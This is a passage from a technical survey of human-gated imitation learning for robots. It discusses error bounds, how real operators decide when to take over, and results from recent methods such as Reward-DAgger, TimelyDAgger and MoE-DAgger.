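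Linear growth can therefore carry over to robots with real-valued actions if the expert's control is stable and the labels represent the states that the learner visits. Takeover labels alone do not represent those states. STAGGER's rate of log B/N does not carry over directly, because it assumes that the policy class is finite and contains the expert, and that the learner can match the labels exactly.

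The exponential lower bound is a worst case. Foster and colleagues found that error did not grow with task length on a walker that also has real-valued actions. Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary cloning on the difficult system from their theorem got worse during training even as its validation loss fell. Policies that committed to several actions at a time avoided exponential growth in error.

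Varied demonstrations can also prevent it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning's error grows only in proportion to T if the expert's control is stable and the expert's states are spread out smoothly enough at every time step, for instance by random noise. Takeovers add some of this variety because they start from states the learner's errors led to. But the theorem requires smooth coverage around the expert's whole route, and takeovers leave gaps wherever the operator saw no reason to step in.

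## How operators really decide to take over, 2025 to 2026

The bounds for human-gated imitation rely on assumptions about the operator. Most assume that the operator decides whether to take over based on what the robot is doing at that moment, lets few bad actions through, or gives corrections that are good labels. Researchers long built such assumptions into simulated operators. Several groups have since measured what people do, and the results cast doubt on all of these assumptions.

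### Stalled progress

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. Eight people with teleoperation experience each supervised a simulated robot arm on three manipulation tasks while it trained by reinforcement learning. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 control steps, about 40,000 of them during takeovers.

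To score these steps, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and estimators for the value V(s) of each state and the value Q(s, a) of each action. The only reward was for success, so V(s) is roughly 0.99^d, where d is the number of steps the reference policy would need to finish. A state 30 steps from the goal has a value of about 0.74.

Takeovers followed plateaus or drops in value (V) for every participant and task. The change in V over the preceding steps distinguished takeovers from non-takeovers much better than the quality of the learner's latest action did. The researchers measured that quality by dividing the value of the learner's action by the value of the best action in the same state, and the ratio was nearly the same whether or not people took over. If operators reacted to single bad actions, as in RLIF's gate model, the ratio should have been lower just before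 a takeover.

The instructions may have contributed, because the researchers had asked participants to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress. However, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a different task in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. Twenty-seven people watched identical recordings of a robot exploring four simulated tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by setting a waypoint. They mostly said they intervened because the robot had stopped, was stuck near a wall or was returning to areas it had already explored. Novices intervened earlier than more experienced operators, who gave the robot time to free itself. One participant reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds.

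The difference between novices and experts is less certain than the reported p-values indicate. Only five participants were experts, and the statistical test treated each person's four decisions as independent.

### A gate with a memory

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a gate model. The chance of a takeover is 0.599 if

V(s_t) − V(s_(t−9)) < −0.158,

and takes a separate background value otherwise. They chose the nine-step window and the threshold by searching for the values that best predicted human takeovers, with one setting for all participants and tasks.

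The table compares this model with two others on held-out data. The last column follows from the published figures, which imply that takeovers occurred on 8.4 per cent of steps.

| Gate model | Takeovers among flagged steps | Takeovers it flagged | Takeovers among other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 17.5% | 60.6% | 4.6% |
| Value of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% | 6.9% |
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

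The progress model is the best of the three predictors, but it is still weak. More than 80% of the steps it flags have no takeover, and it misses about 40% of takeovers.

Its threshold is also a poor match for stalled progress. A robot that stands still has a change in value of zero, which does not trigger the rule. For a robot 30 steps from the goal, a drop of 0.158 means ending up about 54 steps away within nine steps. Dropping an object might cause that, but moving in the wrong direction hardly could. The model may therefore detect setbacks better than stalls, or the value estimates may be noisy.

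Korkmaz and Bıyık proposed a rival model in MILE. They point out that an operator usually has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what the operator expects the robot to do. In their model, a takeover becomes likely when the operator's action is better than the expected robot action by more than the effort of intervening. In a study with ten people and a real robot arm, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network and better than always guessing "no takeover". Teegavarapu and colleagues did not include the MILE model in their held-out comparison. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state and does not account for operators who wait to see whether the robot will recover.

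Operators' expectations depend on history. *When To Seek Help* (2024) models an operator's trust in a robot as a hidden state that is either high or low. In difficult trials, people let the robot continue with probability 0.94 when trust was high and 0.43 when it was low. In easy trials, trust made almost no difference. Parents may decide in a similar way whether to help a child with a hard task. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models this as a decision under uncertainty that depends partly on how likely the parent thinks the child is to succeed.

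### Which bounds allow a history-dependent gate

The takeover-rate bound, with its extra term δT + p_i T, allows a gate with memory because its proof does not depend on why the operator takes over. The theorem by Xue and colleagues assumes that the gate depends on the current state, but a gate with memory meets this assumption if the state is defined to include the recent history. The bound on the distance between state distributions then still holds.

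Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) has more difficulty because it labels individual actions. If an operator tolerates an action after good progress but takes over when the same action follows a setback, EIL labels the action good enough in one run and bad in the other. A policy that uses only the current state can't fit both labels, which raises ε_N.

RLIF's guarantee requires operators to take over more often after bad actions than after acceptable ones. For Luo and colleagues' simulated operators, the two rates differed by 90 percentage points. In the table, real people took over after 11.4 per cent of bad actions and 6.9 per cent of acceptable ones, a gap of 4.5 points. The extra loss from imperfect training is inversely proportional to this gap, so in the earlier example with u = 2 and e = 1 it rises from 2.2 to about 45, on a task where the maximum score is 100. Errors in the learned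 value function may have made the gap for real people look smaller than it is.

The takeover-rate bound still holds but becomes harder to apply. Suppose one run in ten contains a difficult situation like those in *When To Seek Help*. With the same learner, an operator with high trust would take over on 0.6 per cent of runs and one with low trust on 5.7 per cent. The takeover rate can therefore fall simply because the operator's trust grows. The confidence limits for p_i also assume independent runs, but a series of successes may make the operator more lenient on the next run.

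Some training procedures make the gate depend on earlier runs by design. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave their operators written rules. The operator completes the first three to five episodes by hand. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets it continue until time runs out, and steps in early only after seeing the same deviation twice in the same place. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. These rules let the robot explore, but an episode without a takeover may be a complete failure. Takeover rates from such training cannot support the bound, because the miss tolerance δ is as large as the worst mistake the operator deliberately allows.

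### How much a patient operator lets pass

When operators wait for progress to stall before taking over, it is also harder to assume that the miss tolerance δ is small. In one of the tunnels in the study by Jiang and colleagues, the robot kept moving but chose a long, already explored tunnel over a short unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected it. In the Q-OIL study, the actions people let pass were about as good or bad as those just before takeovers. This does not by itself prove that δ is large, because both kinds of action could be nearly harmless.

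A gate with memory can even give a better bound than δT if it limits the total error. Suppose that an operator who adds up recent errors, as in the model by Zhu and colleagues, takes over as soon as the total extra cost in any k consecutive steps exceeds z. Splitting the run into windows of k steps and applying the same chain of hybrid runs as before gives

J(π_i) ≤ J(π_H) + z · ⌈T/k⌉ + u · (average number of takeovers per run),

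where ⌈T/k⌉ is T/k rounded up. The last term covers the action that pushes the total over the limit. This is an extension of the earlier argument and not a published result.

For T = 200, k = 30 and z = 0.5, the middle term is 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. A single action with a cost of 0.5 could pass, so the old bound would need δ = 0.5, which gives δT = 100. Remembering past errors reduces the bound considerably, as long as the operator counts them accurately. If growing trust raises z from 0.5 to 2, the middle term rises to 14.

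The gate fitted to real people is too loose for this to help. It allows a drop of 0.158 in each nine-step window, and a 200-step run has 23 of these, so the total allowed drop is 3.6. A successful run is worth at most 1, so this limit would rule nothing out even if people always reacted when the threshold was crossed, and they often don't.

### Late takeovers and misplaced blame

Delay affects training as well as testing, because most methods infer from the moment of a takeover which actions were wrong. Suppose a car begins to drift at step 5 and the operator takes over at step 35. HG-DAgger labels the recovery from step 35 onwards and learns nothing about the drift. RLIF puts its penalty on step 34 and uses reinforcement learning to trace it back to earlier steps. EIL with a five-step window labels steps 30 to 34 as bad and the start of the drift as good enough. A 30-step window includes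 the start of the drift, but it also labels any sensible actions in between as bad.

Zhu and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested EIL with windows of 5 and 30 steps. EIL worked poorly when they treated every step outside the 5-step window as good, and also when they treated every step inside the 30-step window as bad. For their main comparison, they labelled only the steps outside the 30-step window as good.

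Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the operator afterwards how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had already happened or that nobody could prevent. These ratings allow comparisons between stretches of driving. If an operator with a tolerance of 3 took over at the end of one stretch, and an operator with a tolerance of 2 let another pass, the first stretch must have contained more error. LfDI fits a cost function c(s, a) so that, for two stretches i and j with total costs C_i and C_j, the probability that i is the worse one is

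e^(C_i) / (e^(C_i) + e^(C_j)).

Many such comparisons can show which actions recur in bad stretches, so no fixed labelling window is needed. The learner then imitates the operator during takeovers and minimises the learned cost everywhere else.

The table gives results from a driving simulator with human operators. A run ends if the car crashes, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side.

| Task and measure | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
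|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, distance | 510 | 130 | 928 |
| Highway, terminated | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout, completed | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout, terminated | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection, completed | 52% | 48% | 51% |
| Intersection, terminated | 45% | 44% | 40% |

EIL drove fastest on the highway and always crashed or left the road. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to late takeovers, which led EIL to treat dangerous driving as acceptable. On the other two tasks, EIL terminated slightly less often than HG-DAgger, so bad labels from a poor labelling window are not always worse than none.

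LfDI used more information than the other methods, including the delay ratings and extra runs that ended without supervision. Without the extra runs, its termination rate on the highway rose to 50 per cent, still well below HG-DAgger's. When the researchers replaced the operators' ratings with the tolerance they had asked the operators to aim for, the rate was 58 per cent, so accurate knowledge of the delay accounts for much of the improvement.

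LfDI has no performance guarantee. Its comparisons are valid if operators add up errors and rate their own delays correctly, but a cost function that ranks stretches correctly can still distribute the cost wrongly within each one. Zhu and colleagues partly control this by adding noise to the operator's actions and training the cost function to predict the size of the noise. Without this step, 99 per cent of highway runs terminated.

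### The same failure, watched five times

A designer could correct for a constant delay by moving the labelling window, but inconsistent delays are harder to correct. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent people are. They showed two operators 100 videos of π0, a general-purpose robot policy, failing across 52 tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would intervene.

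For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames (a third of a second). For the second operator, 39 per cent differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13 per cent by more than 100 frames (3.3 seconds). At ten control steps per second, 3.3 seconds is about 33 steps, more than twice the 15-step window that Spencer and colleagues used for EIL.

The experiment isolates timing well because the robot's behaviour was identical each time. But after the first viewing, the operators knew how each video ended, which supervisors of a live robot do not. They also marked a moment in the video instead of taking control. Because there were only two operators, the figures show that large inconsistencies occur but not how common they are.

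The takeover-rate bound still holds when takeover timing is inconsistent, because p_i is a probability and the pairing argument works for a random gate. But late takeovers raise δ. In RLIF, variable timing spreads the penalty over neighbouring steps and reduces the contrast between good and bad actions. In EIL, it gives the same behaviour conflicting labels, much as the inconsistent simulated expert did in the racing game.

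Some inconsistency in when operators take over may help HG-DAgger. An operator who always takes over late never labels the states where an error begins, but one who sometimes takes over early gives those states a positive probability of being labeled, as the reweighting argument requires. However, the designer does not know that probability and so cannot compute the weights.

Zhang and colleagues address inconsistency by having the learner predict a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average. The learner then chooses between actions based on their less favourable outcomes, so it avoids actions that might prompt a takeover. In their simulations, people chose when to intervene but a trained policy supplied the corrections, so poor human control could not affect the results. On the hardest box-moving task, GAINS succeeded in 94 per cent of trials and RLIF in 50 per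 cent, although RLIF received the same task rewards.

It is less clear how much of this gain comes from handling inconsistent timing. Removing the cautious choice of actions lowered the success rate by 13.4 percentage points, while removing a change to the loss function that helps the learner use rare, large rewards lowered it by 30.7 points. The policy that supplied the corrections on this task had also learned with GAINS, which might favour that method.

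### Corrections as labels

Good timing would still leave the question of whether the operator's actions are worth copying. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured this by converting action values into the number of steps needed to finish the task. If n(s, a) is the number of steps needed after action a, and a* is the best action, the score is

n(s, a)/n(s, a*).

On a scale where a perfect action scores 1, demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. Measured over whole takeovers, the robot approached the goal more slowly than under the reference policy in 83 per cent of cases and ended up further away in 30.1 per cent. Even so, the operator's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, so the takeovers carried some useful information.

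The scores are hard to take literally. One small movement followed by perfect control should rarely triple the time to the goal, unless the robot drops something or is almost finished. The value function is a learned estimate and may be least accurate in the awkward states where people take over. The ranking of corrections below demonstrations is more credible than the size of the difference, since both scores come from the same value function.

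The third finding complicates this one. In the states where people had intervened, the final learned policy chose different actions, which the reference value function scored at least as highly as the human ones. Yet people and final policies both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that people and policies had settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A value function trained on one solution might score the other too low, so some corrections that look poor could be the start of a good alternative.

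Both findings challenge the assumption that the labels are correct. If the labels are poor, training only on takeovers guarantees only that the policy will closely imitate the operator's poor recoveries. Labels that show different solutions to the same task also raise the lowest loss a policy can achieve, because a policy that averages a left grasp and a right grasp may miss the object.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest this happens on real robots. People hanging a decorative knot on a small hook acted consistently while picking up the knot but inconsistently near the hook. HG-DAgger learned quickly at first, but its success rate fell to 40 per cent as more poor corrections entered the data. Where people are inconsistent, the researchers' method relies less on imitation and more on a reward for completing the task. Its success rate reached 100 per cent.

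Bounds that measure cost instead of disagreement work better here, since an equally good grasp from the other side adds nothing to δ. Poor corrections affect the takeover-rate bound only on steps the operator drives. If takeovers last 20 steps and happen on 5 per cent of runs, the operator drives an average of one step per run. If the cost of each such step is up to 0.1 higher than in the operator's normal driving, the bound rises by 0.1. By comparison, the p_i T term is 10 when T = 200.

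### Simulated operators and real rankings

The choice of gate model also affects which algorithm appears to work best. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six algorithms on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs, and ranked the algorithms by final success rate. The six included HG-DAgger, RLIF and the researchers' own method, Q-OIL, which gives a bonus reward for steps under the operator's control. The researchers then repeated the comparison with simulated operators that used the progress, action-value and random gates.

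The progress gate reproduced the human ranking exactly (rank correlation 1.0), while the other two gates gave different orders. HG-DAgger looked better under the action-value gate than with people. Its apparent strength in simulation can also come partly from the quality of the corrections. In a separate test, it was competitive when the simulated operator was perfect but got worse as the operator's skill declined.

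A random order of six algorithms has a 1 in 720 chance of matching the human one, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But the human ranking is uncertain, especially where success rates were close, because it comes from only four participants and two tasks. A simulated operator can also rank the algorithms correctly and still take over too often or miss mistakes that a person would catch, which would give misleading values of p_i and δ.

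## Robot results without a matching guarantee, 2025 to 2026

Training on human takeovers has become a common way to improve large robot policies, although it still lacks a guarantee like DAgger's. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Researchers first train a VLA on demonstrations of many tasks, then fine-tune it for a particular one, often with corrections. Success rates usually rise, but few experiments can separate the effect of takeovers from that of having more data.

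### Three methods and their gates

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, fine-tuned a vision-language-action model called π0.5-DROID on a real robot arm. The robot triggers the takeover, using a separate model that estimates from camera images how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The takeover is triggered if this estimate falls steadily by at least 0.05 over the last 75 readings, or if it shows no upward trend over the last 225. A person then teleoperates the arm until the end of the run.

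The table gives success rates after two rounds of training, with 20 rollouts per checkpoint. In the two comparison methods, the robot also asks for help. With ThriftyDAgger it asks in unfamiliar or risky states, and with Diff-DAgger it asks when the policy's training loss on its own proposed action is high.

| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
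| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Reward-DAgger's success rate rose on all four tasks, from an average of 49 per cent to 64 per cent. The figures for individual tasks are imprecise. For block stacking, the 95 per cent interval is 43 to 82 per cent for 13 successes out of 20, and 58 to 92 per cent for 16 out of 20. The experiment had no comparison group trained on extra demonstrations, so some of the improvement may come from the additional data alone.

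In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot also triggers the takeover. It asks for help when the VLA's internal features differ too much from those in successful demonstrations. The threshold adapts. If the expert's first move is to undo what the robot just did, the robot asks earlier next time, and if the policy would have acted as the expert did, the robot asks later.

In simulation, a program supplied the corrections. The researchers changed an object's position, orientation or identity after the initial training, then gave each method the same number of expert actions. Across 15 combinations of task and vision-language-action model, success averaged 70 per cent for TimelyDAgger, 49 per cent for complete demonstrations and 47 per cent for human-gated DAgger. Human-gated DAgger did worse than complete demonstrations in 12 of the 15. However, a fixed rule replaced the human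 and called the expert only after a predefined failure, so the human-gated results are mainly evidence about late takeovers.

TimelyDAgger did better than human-gated DAgger, which did better than training on complete demonstrations, when a real robot had to pick up a cable, pass it between grippers and plug it in. The comparison covers two new socket positions, with 30 consecutive trials per method. The researchers selected which sequences of trials to report, which makes the ranking less reliable.

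In *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, Wang and Kantor (2026) worked only in simulation and used a motion-planning program in place of a human operator. Like a human gate, the program takes over when the policy is about to cause a collision or has stalled, controls the robot for a while, and hands control back. Wang and Kantor also add artificial starting points around each recorded correction, with movements that lead back to it.

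The researchers trained on 500 demonstrations and tested on 100 scenarios, three times each. On a planar, three-jointed arm, plain cloning succeeded in 68 per cent of runs. Five rounds of HG-DAgger raised this to 87 per cent, and the version augmented with artificial starting points reached 89 per cent. On an arm reaching for a lever inside a cramped engine, cloning succeeded in 58 per cent of runs. HG-DAgger was still at 58 per cent after two rounds, while the augmented version reached 69 per cent after one round and 63 per cent after two.

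### Takeovers compared with extra demonstrations

In *MoE-DAgger*, Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a controlled test on a real robot. An arm had to push a cube past a line on the lower or upper shelf of a rack, then withdraw and return home. For each shelf, every method started from the same policy, cloned from 30 demonstrations. A person then controlled the robot for about 115 seconds on the lower shelf and 128 seconds on the upper one, and the methods differed in how they used that time. Each success rate comes from 50 rollouts.

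| Additional data | Lower shelf | Upper shelf |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 48% |
| Complete demonstrations | 58% | 46% |
| Takeovers in randomly chosen phases | 62% | 60% |
| Takeovers triggered by a person | 72% | 68% |
| Takeovers triggered by MoE-DAgger | 84% | 78% |

Across both shelves, policies trained on human-triggered takeovers succeeded in 70 of 100 runs, compared with 52 of 100 for policies trained on extra demonstrations. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is about 4 to 31 percentage points. It covers chance variation in the test runs but not in data collection, because the researchers collected only one dataset per method and shelf. Policies trained on randomly timed takeovers had a success rate between the other two. This suggests that it helped both to collect data in states the learner reached and to let the operator choose when to take over, although neither difference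 from the random-timing result is statistically clear on its own.

The equal budgets also leave out the time people spent watching the robot. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, counted every step on which the expert had to pay attention. With 2,000 such steps in a driving simulator, cloning succeeded in 33 per cent of test drives and HG-DAgger in 61 per cent, even though it collected only about 900 labels. Their robot-gated method reached 82 per cent. The expert was a trained policy, so its attention never lapsed, and the figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, which makes all the methods look better.

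The benefit of takeovers varies greatly between tasks. *DreamVLA* (2026) compares policies for a simulated humanoid, each trained on 800 successful trajectories. Success rates on four tasks were 54, 60, 69 and 18 per cent with three rounds of corrections, and 0, 54, 57 and 0 per cent with ordinary expert trajectories. Corrections added 54 and 18 percentage points on the two tasks that demonstrations alone never solved, and 6 and 12 points on the other two.

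Results from Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, show a similar pattern on a real robot. The researchers trained a VLA on 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations and then added five episodes with takeovers. This allows a rough comparison between five correction episodes and ten more demonstrations, with 25 rollouts per figure:

| Task | 10 demonstrations | 10 plus takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 20 demonstrations |
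|---|---|---|---|
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 0% | 68% | 4% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 40% | 56% | 56% |
| Fold a towel | 32% | 32% | 36% |

None of these comparisons includes DAgger's own protocol. The clutter-retrieval study described earlier compared full labels with demonstrations but had no takeover condition. *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that two rounds of human corrections raised average task progress by about 73 percentage points on two long, two-armed tasks. This before-and-after result does not show how takeovers compare with full labels.

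Some researchers train on the whole corrected run, not just the takeover. This adds the learner's own actions as labels, which is reasonable only if those actions were good enough. *RePO-VLA* (2026) warns against treating the steps that led to a failure as expert supervision. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a cloth-folding competition, kept most of the robot's own steps but reduced the weight of the five seconds before each takeover, down to zero.

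### Possible reasons for success

Researchers often choose tasks in which an expert can rescue the robot. Li and colleagues chose their four main simulated tasks because the expert policy could consistently recover from common failures. This makes the recoverability u small, which also makes DAgger's bound uTε small. If only success at the end counts, u is the most that one wrong action can lower the chance of success when the operator controls the robot afterwards. If the operator can always restore that chance to at least 95 per cent of what it was before the error, u is at most 0.05.

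Even when u is small, it multiplies the learner's whole loss, including the part without labels. In the earlier example of a 200-step lap, the measured loss was 0.005 and the true loss was 0.095. With u = 0.05, the bound on the extra failure rate is 5 per cent using the measured loss and 95 per cent using the true loss. Unlabelled mistakes therefore do less harm in recoverable tasks, but recoverability does not explain why the learner would make few of them.

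Broad initial demonstrations could explain that. A learner that already acts like the operator in most situations has a small unlabelled loss, which takeover-only training never measures. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, success at folding clothes rose from 34 per cent with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84 per cent with 120 hours, without takeovers. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that corrections were probably most useful for undertrained models, because the base policy closed most of the gap with further training alone. But the lemon task stayed at 0 per cent even with 30 demonstrations, so the initial data cannot account for that task's improvement.

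Reward-DAgger, TimelyDAgger and MoE-DAgger all keep the original demonstrations in the training data. In Cheng and Boots's analysis, a large enough weight on demonstrations brings the stability constant θ below 1, so the last policy converges. Old data may also stop the learner from changing its behaviour in states that the takeovers do not cover, where such changes would raise the unlabelled loss. There is little direct evidence, because none of the three papers tests training without the old data. In the box-folding study mentioned earlier, a policy trained on takeovers alone got worse, but the cage around the demonstrations may have been partly responsible.

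People also give better labels when their actions move the robot. Better labels would reduce εᵍ_N, the takeover loss of the best available policy, and make that loss a more accurate measure of what the operator wants. Most of the evidence for this comes from older work, such as the 2018 driving experiment and the comparison of joystick and mouse commands. Better labeling cannot be the main reason for the gains in *DreamVLA*, the driving simulator or the three-jointed arm, because a program supplied the corrections in those experiments, and its labels are equally good whether or not it has control.

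Finally, repeated rounds may make takeovers rarer. This would reduce p_i, the chance of at least one takeover per run, and so the p_i T term in the takeover-rate bound. When only final success counts, one run can lose at most 1, so the bound becomes

learner's failure rate ≤ operator's failure rate + δT + p_i.

In the household study, success at folding clothes rose from 58 per cent to 74, 82 and then 93 per cent over three rounds. If an operator would have stepped in on every run that was going to fail, p_i was still at least 7 per cent after the last round.

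Reward-DAgger's results allow a more direct estimate of how often the robot asked for help. Li and colleagues' score is the success rate of robot and human together, divided by one plus the share of runs with a takeover. Each score comes from 20 runs, so only certain fractions are possible, and most of the published scores fit just one. They imply that the share of runs with a request for help fell from 85 to 70 per cent for the marker, from 60 to 55 per cent for the bread and from 70 to 30 per cent for the basket. For block stacking, it rose from 30 to 40 per cent in the last round.

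Takeovers became rarer on three tasks, but even the lowest rate adds 30 percentage points to the bound. The basket policy failed on only 10 per cent of its runs, so the bound is very loose here. Some requests came during runs the learner would have completed by itself.

### Unneeded recoveries and stalled progress

Wang and Kantor point out that long stretches of expert control can carry the robot far from the states the learner reaches on its own. Reward-DAgger and TimelyDAgger both let the expert finish the run. If the expert takes over at step 80 of 200, the run yields 120 labels, but only the first is certain to be for a state the learner's own actions led to. Letting the expert finish therefore puts no limit on how far the training states can be from the learner's own.

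TimelyDAgger's timing experiment shows that such corrections can still be very useful. On one drawer task, the success rate was 42 per cent when the expert took over at the start of each run and 78 per cent when the expert took over at step 80, with the same number of expert actions. An immediate takeover is a complete demonstration, and much of it repeats what the policy can already do. With later takeovers, more of the labels covered the part of the task that had changed. The benefit came from choosing a useful part of the task to demonstrate, which is a different mechanism from the one in DAgger's proof.

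Policies can also learn to make recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted 214 of these movements in 120 successful episodes by policies trained with HG-DAgger on ordinary takeovers. The count was 21 when operators had worn a headset that showed the robot's planned path, which let them step in before an error. But compared with ordinary takeovers, these early ones raised success on only two of the four tasks. They made no difference on one and lowered success on the other.

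The unneeded recoveries happen in states where an operator would see no reason to take over, so the takeover loss would not include them. These episodes all succeeded, so the recoveries may have done no harm beyond wasting time. *RaC* reports that success increased linearly with the number of recovery manoeuvres a policy performed. Being able to retry makes a robot more reliable, but a policy that depends on retries has not learned to avoid the original mistake. This dependence is a milder version of the counterexample from *Expert Intervention Learning*, in which the learner copies the recovery perfectly and needs it on every run.

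Progress stalled on the engine-lever task. Most failures were collisions within the first second, so the takeovers covered little of what went wrong. The unlabelled loss was high, and another round of the same kind of data did not reduce it. The artificial starting points helped without any new corrections, which suggests that missing coverage was part of the problem.

Badly timed requests have a similar effect. Heo and colleagues tested a simpler gate that asked for help whenever the policy seemed unsure which phase of the task it was in. With as much human time as the other methods, the policy succeeded 62 per cent of the time on the lower shelf and 52 per cent on the upper one, little better than with extra demonstrations. The researchers also replayed the gates on recorded runs and selected the 15 highest-ranked runs per shelf for each gate. Only 3 per cent of the simpler gate's first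 requests came at a useful time in a run that later failed, compared with 83 per cent for MoE-DAgger. Many of the simpler gate's requests came during normal transitions between phases.

Even when takeovers are well timed, operators can spend too many of them on rare problems. *Learning to Fold* describes collecting corrections mainly for the hardest starting positions, and suggests that practising clean folds from easy ones would probably have earned a higher score.

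### Measuring how error grows with task length

The success rates above cannot show whether human-gated training removes the quadratic growth in error. The samples are small, and two failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 3 to 30 per cent. More runs of the same test would narrow that range, but measuring growth requires tests at more than one task length.

A success rate also does not show the effect that the theorem describes. In the quadratic bound, an early error adds more to the total loss than a late one, but either counts as one failure in a success rate. If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the expert's steps, it departs from the expert's behaviour in at most a share Tε of runs, so its failure rate is at most Tε above the expert's, a bound that is already linear in T.

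A better test would let the robot run alone on versions of a task with different lengths and record how many steps it spends off course. Suppose two learners make errors at the same rate, with at least one error in about 10 per cent of 100-step runs. The first learner never recovers, and the second always gets back on course within ten steps. When the task grows from 100 to 800 steps, the first learner's average time off course rises from about 5 steps to about 259, a factor of 51, while the second learner's rises by a factor of about 8. With 140 runs of the short version, the standard error of the first learner's average would be about 30 per cent of that average, which is small enough to tell these factors apart.

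The longer version should repeat the same kind of work, such as more laps of a track, because new skills would add difficulties unrelated to compounding errors. The robot must not return to a clean starting position between repetitions, because errors would then not carry over and even the first learner's time off course would grow linearly.

To isolate the effect of takeovers, researchers would need to train policies on equal numbers of labels from demonstrations, takeovers and full labelling of the learner's states, with several independently collected datasets of each kind. An expert could also label a random sample of states from the unsupervised runs to estimate the learner's true loss at each length. This matters because the bounds describe growth for a fixed ε.

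Such a test would need 3,360 runs, with three kinds of data, four datasets of each kind, and 140 runs for each dataset at each of two lengths. *SimPT* (2026) notes that collecting corrections and repeatedly evaluating policies on real robots already takes so much expert time and hardware that it limits systematic comparisons. A simulator could supply the runs with less of both, provided that the simulated operator takes over when a person would.
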